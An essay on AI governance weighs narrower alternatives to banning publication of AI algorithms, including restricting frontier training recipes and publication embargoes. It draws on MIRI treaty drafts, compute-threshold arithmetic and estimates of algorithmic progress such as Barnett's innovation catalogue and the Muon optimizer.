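# Narrower alternatives to banning publication of AI algorithms

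## What a publication ban would forbid and what a narrower rule must achieve

A publication ban on AI algorithms would forbid anyone to publish, teach or share a whole class of research on how to build AI systems. The idea comes from proposals to halt the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far outperforms people at every intellectual task. People who favour a halt doubt that anyone could control ASI, and some think it would most likely cause human extinction. Their proposals start with computer chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which governments can find and inspect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has drafted detailed agreements that would also restrict research and outlaw publishing the restricted work.

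Papers matter because AI methods spread easily in writing. A team might find that rearranging a neural network's layers gives a better model for the same amount of computation, then post a paper describing the change, often with code. Other teams rebuild the method, try it on small models and keep it if it works. Nothing physical changes hands, and nobody can recall the paper afterwards. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, spread this way after Google researchers described it in 2017. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

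### How better methods undo a limit on chips

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability. Despite the name, it also includes the effect of better training data, which may account for most of the fall. Anson Ho explains this in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends.

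Researchers measure computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. A method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it reduces the FLOP needed to reach the same performance. With a gain of 3, a training run of 10²² FLOP performs as well as a run of 3 × 10²² FLOP without the method. Gains from separate methods roughly multiply. If the FLOP needed for a given performance fall by a factor of *g* every year, a model that takes *C* FLOP to train today will take *C*/*g*ᵗ FLOP after *t* years.

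Better training methods could undermine a chip-based halt. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, but not for smaller ones. Inspectors also wouldn't monitor clusters no more powerful than 16 H100s (the H100 is a standard Nvidia AI chip, and sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025). At half their rated speed, sixteen H100s would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP and about two weeks to perform 10²². So if better methods cut the computation needed for a dangerous model a hundredfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP, an unmonitored cluster could train it in about two weeks.

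How soon that could happen depends on *g*, and estimates of it vary widely. At the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues use, a hundredfold drop takes a little over four years. Ho's best guess is tenfold, which gives two years, though his 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold and he calls the evidence shoddy. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the cheapest model to reach each level of capability, and its estimate gives less than fourteen months. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6-fold a year, which gives nearly ten years, but it holds data and model size fixed and so leaves out much of what the other estimates count.

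All these numbers come from a period when researchers published a great deal and trained on ever larger machines. A halt would change both, and the rate would presumably fall. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses informally that criminalizing frontier research would reduce the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its former level. He calls the figure speculative, and it seems hard to make it more certain in advance.

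Monitoring chips could only partly replace restrictions on publication. Inspectors could check that training in monitored data centres uses no new methods, which would keep those methods off the biggest machines. But people could still discover and use new methods on small machines. Scher reports an earlier finding by his colleague Peter Barnett that about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two large open models, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher knows of no way to detect every cluster of that size. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research if they wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months.

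### The two MIRI drafts

MIRI has published two versions of such limits. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The agreement by Scher and colleagues followed in November 2025. Article VIII of each covers research on better AI chips and on ways of spreading training over many scattered sites, but the two differ on algorithms.

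| | Book treaty | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | Any improvement that raises capability or efficiency | Improvements that would "significantly" raise capability toward superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computation |
| AI paradigms beyond machine learning | All research | Research that would "materially advance" toward ASI |
| Work on specific applications | No exemption in the research article | Permitted and encouraged, unless it advances general capabilities |
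| Final say over changes to the boundary | Majority of a 15-country council | A council that starts as the United States and China, acting by consensus |

The book treaty refers to methods behind "frontier models", the most capable general-purpose models of their time, but the word "frontier" does little to narrow its scope. MIRI defines the methods as the broad set used across AI development, including network architectures, optimizers (the rules by which training adjusts a network), the selection and generation of data, ways of dividing work among chips, and reinforcement learning. The definition excludes techniques that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as better prompting. It sets no minimum size for an improvement, so it covers a paper that makes an optimizer 1% faster. It also covers any work on AI that does not learn from data.

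Under both drafts, an international office called the Research Controls division sorts Restricted research into two classes. Researchers may continue Controlled research, but their government must monitor it and open it to the division for review. Banned research (which the November 2025 text calls "prohibited") must stop, and each government must prevent it on its territory. The publication ban itself is part of a wider rule that forbids countries to assist or share Banned research, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The list is long partly because a project can span several countries, with the employer in one, the researcher in another and the chips in a third.

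Neither draft defines the line between Controlled and Banned, so a researcher could read both articles and still not know whether next month's paper would be lawful. The division would draw that line and revise it as circumstances change. Under the book treaty, the agency's head can also move the boundary of restricted research immediately, for thirty days, if waiting would pose a security risk. Scher, writing a few months later about how to verify such rules, also leaves the boundaries open.

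The November 2025 paper also describes one rule in its article and another in its commentary. The article covers only research that would materially advance ASI or undermine verification. In the notes to that article, however, Scher and colleagues write that the prohibition would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train or more capable. That sentence is close to the book treaty's wording and may be left over from the earlier draft, but the difference matters. Suppose eleven papers each cut the cost of training by 10%. A reviewer applying the article as written would pass every one, because none is dramatic on its own. Together, if the savings multiply, they cut the cost by a factor of 3.2, which is a full year of progress at the rate the paper assumes. The article would therefore allow the slow accumulation that its drafters give as their first reason for restricting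 research, while the rule in the notes would forbid most of what machine learning conferences publish.

### Breadth and openness

Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they defend this restriction as necessary for three reasons. First, computing gets cheaper every year, which would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous, and they think monitoring those computers would be wrong even if it were possible. Second, progress comes in jumps, like the transformer, with little warning. Third, an approach outside deep learning might succeed with far less computation, in which case limits on chips would not stop it.

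Each ground favours a wide rule, because a narrow one requires someone to recognise a dangerous paper before it is published. Scher concedes that the downstream effects of research are inherently hard to predict. Many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important show their full value only at scale, so neither the author nor a reviewer may know what a paper is worth when it appears. Barnett also classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. For example, a censor who wrongly holds back a harmless paper can release it the next year, but cannot undo the publication of a dangerous one.

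This is a strong argument for caution in doubtful cases, but a weaker one for the claim that a broad ban avoids the trouble of drawing lines. A broad ban still needs a line, drawn where AI research meets other fields. The November 2025 notes mention kinds of non-standard AI as possible future targets, including brain-inspired AI and connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, which is ordinarily considered neuroscience. Optimizers are a subject in applied mathematics, so somebody would still have to decide which convergence theorems count as improvements to AI training, and would have many more theorems to judge than under a narrower rule.

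One argument for openness is that outsiders can check published work. Ho writes in his Epoch AI essay that he had modelled algorithmic progress in a paper by assuming that all laboratories have equally good software at any one time. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, pointed out that this assumption is false and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the estimate. Ho describes the objection as potentially devastating. Whitfill could raise it because the method was available to read. Policy on a halt depends on such estimates, and a ban on sharing work about training efficiency would make them harder to check.

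A publication ban would also block some shared benefits. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts the central premise of the ban's supporters, that better algorithms will probably let people develop ASI on widely accessible hardware in the long run. But it reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that channelling AI development may be more feasible than restricting it, and that even one country's safety research could make every country's practices safer. Other countries can benefit this way only if they can see the research. Work on making AI systems safe often uses the same experiments and tools as work on making them capable, so a ban broad enough to stop capabilities work would also hamper some safety work.

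Scher warns that governments could use the systems for verifying research limits to carry out political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate science, and that well-meaning officials could cause unintended harm by writing the rules badly. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, since without a halt perhaps one to ten people would end up in control of a superintelligence. That argument supports a complete halt, in which companies stop training and stop looking for better methods, but not a publication ban on its own. If companies may go on discovering methods but nobody may publish them, the knowledge stays with the firms that already own the chips, and universities and smaller countries lose their main way of keeping up. The November 2025 notes suggest that governments could begin with domestic limits on publication and funding, so a ban on papers might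 well arrive years before any limit on what companies do in private.

### Four narrower rules and two tests

Between a broad ban and no rule at all lie at least four options:

- A restriction on training recipes would keep back only the full set of choices that someone needs to reproduce a frontier model's training run, such as the data mixture, the settings, the order of stages and the fixes for failures.
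- An embargo would let every result appear, but only after a fixed delay.
- Pre-publication review would send papers to a body with power to clear, change, delay or stop each one, a device that Scher also lists among his ways of verifying a research ban.
- Tiered access would make a finding public while only approved groups received the method behind it.

Any of the four could be a condition of funding, a voluntary norm or a law. In the United States, a law would have to overcome the courts' strong presumption against government orders that stop speech in advance.

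Rules can be compared on two tests. The first is how much a rule slows the spread of capability-relevant methods, those that make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. This depends on how large a gain the withheld methods offer and on rediscovery time, which is how long others take to find a method themselves or learn it through a leak. If rivals would work out a technique in two months, a rule that hides it for a year delays them by only two months. Secrecy that companies already practise doesn't count as an effect of the rule. Rediscovery will probably get faster as AI systems take over more of the research, since a laboratory with capable AI researchers relies less on other people's papers. Barnett expects restrictions aimed at human researchers to become much less effective at that point.

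The other test is how much adjacent science a rule leaves alone. Adjacent science uses or resembles AI methods but doesn't aim at more capable general AI. It includes statistics, optimization, neuroscience, and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained network). The loss is visible when a censor blocks papers, and less visible when papers are delayed or published without useful detail, or when researchers don't start projects because the rule is unclear.

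A ban like the book treaty's would probably slow the spread of methods about as much as any rule about publishing can, but it would badly harm adjacent science. A narrower rule is worth having if it keeps most of the delay and does only a small part of that harm. How much harm is acceptable depends on how likely one thinks catastrophe is. Someone who expects extinction will accept the loss of many papers on optimization to gain a year, but even they have reason to ask whether losing those papers contributes to the delay.

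## Restricting only the training recipes of frontier models

A rule that restricts only the training recipes of frontier models would let a researcher publish a new optimizer, but a company that used it to train a frontier model could not publish the settings that made it work. Few organisations train frontier models, so the rule would leave nearly all adjacent science unrestricted. It would do more to slow the spread of capability-relevant methods if most of their value lies in the recipe rather than in the idea, which would stay public.

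### Choosing a trigger

A drafter first has to decide which work the rule covers. It could cover papers whose experiments used more than a set amount of computation. Authors can add up the total before they submit, and a reviewer can check it from the size of each model and the amount of training text. The limit could be 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring starts in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

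The restriction could instead depend on how much computation was used to train the model that the research is for. A company that trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, would have to keep that model's training recipe secret. This works for a complete recipe, which belongs to one model, but not for a single method, because someone who tests an optimizer on a tiny network can't know which models other people will train with it.

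Measured capability comes closer to what supporters of a halt worry about. Regulators would test a finished model and restrict its recipe if the model scored above a set level. This is practical for recipes, because a developer finishes the model before publishing a report on it. AI companies have recently discussed using pretraining loss, which measures how well a language model predicts text after its long first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the later stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. According to figures from the same post, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost identical loss but scored 130, 133 and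 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. A trigger based on loss would not distinguish between these models, and a developer could avoid the restriction by doing more reinforcement learning instead, so regulators would have to test the finished model.

The restriction would be easiest to administer if a regulator listed perhaps a dozen companies and forbade them to publish the training recipes for any of their models. But the list would go out of date whenever a new company caught up, and it would leave out universities, which have contributed several of the methods used in today's models.

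### Deciding what to withhold

Next, the drafter has to divide the recipe into parts. The division below would restrict the parts someone needs to repeat a large training run and allow the rest to be published.

| Part of the work | Withheld | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Proportions, filters and order used in the full run | General description of sources; public datasets |
| Settings | Learning rates, batch sizes and length of each stage at full scale | Settings for small test models |
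| Methods | Which methods the developer kept or dropped at full scale | The method itself, proofs and small tests |
| Failures | Causes of failed large runs and the fixes | Failures that bear on safety |
| Measurements | Formulas fitted to choose model size and amount of data | Total FLOP, loss and test scores |

Under this restriction, a company that found a better optimizer could publish the update rule, a proof that the method converges, and a test on a network of 100 million parameters. It could not publish the learning rate it used for its largest model, or the fact that training failed halfway through and recovered only after engineers changed a setting.

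Models with downloadable weights complicate the division. Anyone with the files can see the number of layers, the type of attention and most other features of the architecture, although the files don't directly disclose the data mixture or the learning rate. A developer that releases weights therefore publishes part of the recipe even if its report omits it, and a rule that ignored this would protect less than it appears to.

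### Most methods start in small experiments

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) studies caps on computation, but its catalogue also shows which papers a computation trigger would reach. It lists 36 pretraining innovations that contributed to Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For the paper that introduced each innovation, Barnett estimated the total FLOP that went into all the models, including the comparison runs, and recorded the combined speed of the chips. Some authors gave him their figures directly. *Attention Is All You Need*, for example, which introduced the Transformer, trained all its models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, using a total of 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

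He then counted how many of the innovations would have fitted under various caps. About half needed no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. Scher's figure of about half for eight H100s comes from the same count.

Barnett picks out six methods as examples, and all six fall far below a trigger of 10²² FLOP:

| Method | Purpose | FLOP in the original experiments | Share of the trigger |
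|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into pieces for the model | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 0.09% |
| AdamW | Optimizer | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.2% |
| Transformer | Network design | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.4% |
| RMSNorm | Keeps signals inside the network at a steady size | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.4% |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 6% |
| ZeRO | Spreads the memory load of training over many chips | Negligible | About 0% |

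In the full catalogue, 24 of the 36 innovations fall below 10²² FLOP. The twelve above it include both studies of scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model improves with more computation. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 exceed the trigger. A rule set at 10²² FLOP would have missed the Transformer in 2017, but it would catch a good part of what companies like DeepSeek and Meta have published since.

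Some of that growth comes more from plentiful chips than from need. Barnett expects that researchers short of computation would run smaller experiments and abandon weak ideas sooner. Authors facing a trigger would have the same incentive, and some would leave their largest run out of the paper. The idea would still be public, but readers wouldn't learn how well it works at scale. This evasion is tolerable under this rule because the drafter wants to withhold evidence from large runs.

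Another weakness is that a trigger based only on FLOP would miss methods for running big clusters. Nine of the 36 innovations, including ZeRO, are methods of this kind that took almost no FLOP to develop. Most of them reorganise a calculation without changing its result, so nobody has to train a model to prove that they work. Their developers did need a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO took the equivalent of about fifty H100s, and one method for dividing work among chips took nearly 480. Adding a hardware trigger would catch most of the nine.

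The hardware result is less certain than the FLOP result. Thirteen of the 36 entries have no hardware figure, and ten of those used more than 10²² FLOP, so the true share that fits on eight H100s may be below half. Barnett's totals also leave out failed experiments and later checks at larger scale. A publication rule would miss them too unless it required researchers to count the runs they don't report.

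### Gains that grow with scale

Counting papers gives the Transformer and a small saving in memory equal weight. The relevant measure is each method's compute-equivalent gain, which can depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the gain as a function of compute. If the old method needs *C* FLOP to reach some level of performance and the new one needs *C*/*f*(*C*), the gain at that scale is *f*(*C*). This function is constant for a scale-invariant method and grows with *C* for a scale-dependent one.

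*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts network, which uses only some of its parts for each piece of text, has a gain of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. A law that restricted "methods with a gain above 2" would have to state the scale at which to measure the gain. It would also have to name the older method used for comparison, because Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can appear to improve by 63% a year against one baseline and not at all against another.

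The researchers started with ablation experiments, which change one component of a model at a time. They swapped the optimizer, activation function and other parts of a small Transformer, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes affected this amount by less than a factor of 2. All the changes together, including the step from the LSTM (an older design that reads text one piece after another) to the Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so doing the same with the gains reported for published techniques would overstate their combined effect.

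The scaling experiments came next. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, none above 29 million parameters, and plotted loss against computation. For both designs, the part of the loss that training can remove follows a power law, falling in proportion to *C* raised to a negative exponent. Let the exponents be −*a* for the LSTM and −*b* for the Transformer. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the gain gives

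*f*(*C*) ∝ *C*^(1 − *a*/*b*).

The gain is constant if *a* and *b* are equal, and grows with the size of the run if *b* is larger. The measured *b* was larger, with the Transformer's advantage rising from 7.9 at a high loss to 29 at a lower one. Transformers with and without the refinements invented after 2017 had nearly the same exponent, so those refinements seem to help about equally at every run size.

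The other scale-dependent change corrected a formula for balancing a network's size against the amount of text it is trained on when computation is fixed. In 2020 a team led by Kaplan, then at OpenAI, recommended spending most of any extra computation on size. In 2022 a DeepMind team found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, and used the finding to train a model called Chinchilla. Later researchers traced the earlier error to using small test models, not counting some of the parameters, and fixing the length of the warm-up period at the start of training. The two formulas give similar results at small scale but increasingly different ones as training runs grow.

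Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the level of notable models in 2023. At that level, the Transformer accounts for a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction for 3.7-fold, and everything else they included for 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, they compare logarithms. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer makes up 72% of the total gain and the Chinchilla correction 16%, or 88% together.

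The small experiments are good evidence that the two designs have different slopes at small scale, but not that the slopes hold over a millionfold increase in computation, which is roughly how far the extrapolation reaches from the start of the fitted curves. If the exponent of *f* were off by 0.05, the final gain would be off by a factor of two. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slope by 25% either way, the two changes still made up most of the total, so the ranking of the changes is more reliable than the figure of 352. The 3.7 comes from a calculation that assumes developers followed the 2020 formula. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, although better data may be the largest source of progress. The 88% is therefore a share of only the gains they could reconstruct, and a withheld data mixture might contribute more or less than any change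 on their list.

### Is it enough to hide what works at scale?

These results suggest a case for the recipe rule. If small tests can't separate the best ideas from the merely decent ones, a rival with a thousand papers but few chips would have to guess which ideas to try. A published recipe would show it which ones survived a large run, and so would be more useful than the papers that proposed them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that methods it classed as compute-dependent made small language models worse, and matched the baseline only as the models grew.

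The Chinchilla correction fits this argument well. It provides better numbers for dividing up a computing budget, not a new technique, and the experiments behind it used about 10²³ FLOP, ten times the trigger. If DeepMind had kept it private, others would have gone on using 3.7 times as much computation as they needed at the 2023 scale, until someone repeated the work. A rich competitor could have done that quickly, since 350 H100s running at half their rated speed could perform 10²³ FLOP in about a week.

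The rule would have missed the Transformer, which matters far more. Its inventors used a small fraction of the computation that would trigger the rule, and its advantage over the LSTM was already widening in the tiny models trained by Gundlach and colleagues. They knew in hindsight which design had won, but anyone who trains several small models and compares how fast they improve with scale has a fair chance of spotting a method that will do well in large ones. Sanderson and colleagues also note that researchers often first identify compute-dependent methods in small experiments. A 10²² FLOP trigger would have caught 16% of the reconstructed gains and missed the 72% that came from the Transformer.

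Scale dependence also gives little reassurance about hidden clusters. The total gain of 3,360 applies at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, barely above the level at which the agreement by Scher and colleagues would start to monitor training, so an unmonitored group could get nearly all of it. Future methods may help only at 10²⁵ FLOP or more, in which case keeping them secret would mainly hold back other large developers.

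Secrets of this kind are also short. An engineer who changes jobs can reveal in one sentence that a new optimizer works on the former employer's largest model. A data mixture or a long list of fixes is harder to remember. The rule would work best if it focused on those, since trying to hide which architecture a company chose would probably achieve little.

### Muon, a method that no trigger would have stopped

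The recent history of the optimizer Muon shows how a method can fail to trigger any restriction. Each layer's parameters form a grid of numbers, and at each training step an optimizer calculates a grid of changes to add to them. Usually a few patterns dominate those changes. Muon averages the changes over recent steps, then evens out the strength of their patterns before applying them, so the layer also learns from the weaker patterns.

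Keller Jordan and others developed Muon in public speed contests. In early results, it cut the record for training a small image classifier on one chip from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds, and made the record for matching the smallest version of GPT-2 1.35 times faster (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024, *Muon*). In the language contest, entrants use eight H100s to train a model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The record started at 45 minutes. According to Dial (2025), in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, it had fallen to 3 minutes by January 2025 and to 2 minutes and 20 seconds by that autumn.

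Even at full rated speed, eight H100s perform only about 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2 minutes and 20 seconds, so a contestant could repeat the record run nearly ten thousand times before reaching 10²² FLOP. The model had 124 million parameters and no dangerous abilities, and it was not trained by a frontier company, so none of the four triggers would have applied.

A ban on publishing papers would also have had little to stop, because Jordan chose not to write a formal paper about Muon. He saw no link between publishable results for an optimizer and whether it works, and wrote, "I only trust speedruns." Dial notes that many of the later improvements had appeared only in the contest's code repository. A law limited to journals and conferences would miss those improvements, and to catch them it would have to cover code in hobbyists' repositories.

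Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, then used Muon to train large models, including Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Its engineers found that some parameters grew too large over a long run, and they fixed this with weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at every step. In the speed contest, ordinary weight decay had done more harm than good. So the fix was recipe knowledge that experiments on the small models could not have revealed, and the rule would have covered it. But weight decay is a standard tool, and another team that saw its parameters growing would probably have tried it within days. Moonshot also published the fix, and an American law would not have applied to the company.

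The number of such ideas is likely to grow. Prime Intellect, an AI company, has had AI agents work on a version of the contest in which only the optimizer and its settings may change. One agent kept stopping, and another spent hours on the same few settings. But the experiments cost so little that even inefficient agents can find something.

### Recipes that developers publish anyway

Barnett chose Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 partly because their developers had described the training in great detail. Developers of open models often publish such reports. DeepSeek-V3's report covers the model's architecture, the use of low-precision arithmetic and a method of predicting several words at once. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, also releases the training data and code for its OLMo models. DataComp-LM, a project led by academics, published a method for selecting training data after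 experiments that Barnett estimates used more than 10²³ FLOP.

A national rule would cover only some of these training recipes. Four of the twelve innovations in Barnett's catalogue that exceed 10²² FLOP came from DeepSeek, whose methods were competitive. Sanderson and colleagues compare DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with a Llama model that took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. While one capable developer keeps publishing, withholding other developers' recipes slows the rest of the world only where those recipes contain something the published ones don't. An agreement that included both the United States and China could close most of that gap, but it would need inspectors to check what companies publish in two languages and on many websites.

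The leading closed companies already largely keep their training recipes secret. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers." A legal restriction would add little to this secrecy, beyond making it harder for a company to change its mind and publish.

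The burden of the rule would therefore fall on developers that now publish by choice, and their reports are the ones valuable to science. Interpretability researchers use open recipes to study how a network's abilities emerge during training, which they can't do without knowing the training data and its order. This work could continue as long as the trigger stays well above the models that universities and nonprofits train.

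### How a trigger drifts

Keeping such a restriction limited to frontier models is difficult, because better methods change what a given number of FLOP can do. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish said a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone can miss capable models. Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it supported California's law on frontier AI, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ instead.

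Kaplan's statement covers most of the company's models, but not necessarily the largest. In the LessWrong discussion started by *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), another user guesses that the most capable Claude model took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Plan A, a proposal also mentioned in that discussion, takes the opposite approach to the recipe rule. It would make all algorithmic progress public, on the theory that inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit it. As frontier models need less computation, that theory becomes weaker, and so does the recipe rule's assumption that ideas are safe to publish without the settings.

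Lowering the compute threshold brings in more developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would burden smaller companies and favour rich ones. He was discussing safety duties, but the objection applies more strongly to restrictions on publishing training recipes, because small developers often publish their methods to attract staff and users, and large developers don't need to.

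Unlike a trigger based on the finished model, which a regulator would have to keep lowering, one based on experiments would have to be raised over time. Barnett found that the computation behind new methods, excluding those that used almost none, grew about 2.5-fold a year, and projects a median of 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. A trigger fixed at 10²² would then catch most of these papers, whether or not they had anything to do with frontier models. Capability tests also need revision, but they directly measure the capabilities that the rule is meant to address. For complete recipes, the most durable approach is probably to set a low computation threshold above which developers must only have their models tested, and to use the test results to determine whether the recipes stay private.

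### Laws that require disclosure

Other laws require developers to disclose information about how they trained their models. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also document the training process, including the main design choices and the computation used, and give this documentation to regulators on request. California's Assembly Bill 2013, from the same year, requires developers of generative AI to post a description of their training datasets. If a restriction on training recipes covered the data mixture, a company could be unable to obey both it and these laws.

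Much of the conflict disappears if the recipe rule applies only to what companies publish. A company would give regulators the full documentation and publish a summary that names the kinds of data but omits the proportions and filters. Copyright holders want to know whether a company used their work, and they rarely need to know that it made up 3% of the data in the last stage of training. They do sometimes need to know about filters, such as whether a company removed pirated books, and a regulator would have to settle those cases one at a time.

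California's Senate Bill 53, a frontier AI law that Anthropic supported, requires large developers to publish safety documents but lets them remove passages to protect trade secrets or public safety. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere, so its handling of removals may become a model for other places.

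Even a careful version of this arrangement keeps important evidence from readers, as METR's assessment of Anthropic shows. METR could state its main conclusions and list the important evidence it had to leave out. But it reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to read it. Outside critics are most useful on evidence of that kind. To keep some of their help, a rule restricting recipes should still allow companies to publish aggregate measurements. Davidson asks companies to publish how well their newest methods perform when they train a model with only the previous year's amount of computation. Policymakers could use that figure to see how fast methods are improving, and rivals would find almost nothing in it to copy.

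## Delaying publication

An embargo can apply to a paper however small its experiments are, so it could cover methods like the Transformer and Muon, which a restriction on training recipes would let through. After six months, say, the authors could publish everything, including their settings. A wrong decision would delay a paper by some months rather than suppress it, so drafters can reasonably apply an embargo to more papers than they would a ban.

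### How an embargo would work

The drafter must first decide which papers to hold. Holding every machine learning paper would be simple but would also delay work on tumour detection and weather forecasts. The rule could instead cover papers that report a compute-equivalent gain above a threshold, such as 1.2 at a stated scale. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, proposes judging a result by how much harm it could do, how soon, and how much skill and equipment a misuser would need. By those criteria, a method that any student could apply next week is a stronger candidate for a hold than one that needs ten thousand chips. But methods that need little computing power are also the ones that other people are likely to find soonest.

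The embargo could start when the authors deposit the finished paper with the office that runs it. If it started when the experiments ended, authors would have a reason to claim an early date. If it started when a journal accepted the paper, it would add to a wait that can already last many months. A deposit also gives the authors a dated receipt, which helps if somebody else publishes the same idea first.

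The hold should end early if another team publishes the method, or if the method leaks in enough detail for people to use it, because holding the paper then only punishes its authors. A rumour shouldn't be enough, or authors could end the hold on their own papers with an anonymous post. The office should also release a paper early if people need it to make existing systems safer.

Extensions are the easiest way for a six-month embargo to turn into a ban. The power to extend an embargo should therefore belong to someone other than the authors' employer or the official who imposed it. That person should have to give a written reason specific to the paper, and should be able to extend the embargo only once.

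### What a delay is worth

If better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of *g* each year, someone who learns of each improvement *D* years late needs *g*ᴰ times as much computation to get the same result. A six-month embargo would therefore multiply the computation they need by the square root of *g*.

The usual historical figure is a threefold improvement a year. As MIRI summarises it, Ho and others estimated this in 2024 from pretraining between 2012 and 2023. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, later arrived at about sixfold. They started by putting 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Then they modelled a model's capability as

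capability = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *F* is the training FLOP and *b* stands for the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they looked at three families of Llama models. Members of each family shared a training recipe and differed in computation, so the slope within a family showed how much capability extra computation buys. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

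| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Value of six months |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, with data and model size fixed | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3 | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 | 2.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the best methods | 9 | 3.0 |
| MIRI, cheapest models at each level | 16 to 60 | 4.0 to 7.7 |

The sixfold figure is uncertain, mostly because *k* is uncertain. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold improvement and the Llama 3.1 family gives twentyfold, while the full range is from no improvement to fiftyfold. At those extremes, six months would make either no difference or a sevenfold difference.

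*The Price of Progress* (2025) also gives a threefold figure, but for the cost of running models rather than training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists that figure beside a halving of training computation every eight months and a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about fourfold a year. These figures measure different things, so their close match is less reassuring than it looks.

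The gap between the frontier and everyone else would be smaller than *g*ᴰ, because part of *g* comes from better data and from methods that companies never publish, and an embargo on papers would affect neither. Other people would also work out some of the held methods themselves. The gap wouldn't grow over time, because after the first six months papers would appear at the old rate, each six months late.

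This upper bound assumes that the embargo doesn't slow discovery. Suppose each advance takes a year of work, which can't begin until the previous advance is public. A six-month embargo would then cut the number of advances in six years from six to four. If each advance brought a threefold improvement, methods would end up nine times worse than without the embargo, far more than the factor of 1.7. In practice, authors can build on their own unpublished work, and large companies have plenty of it, so the slowdown would mostly affect universities and small firms.

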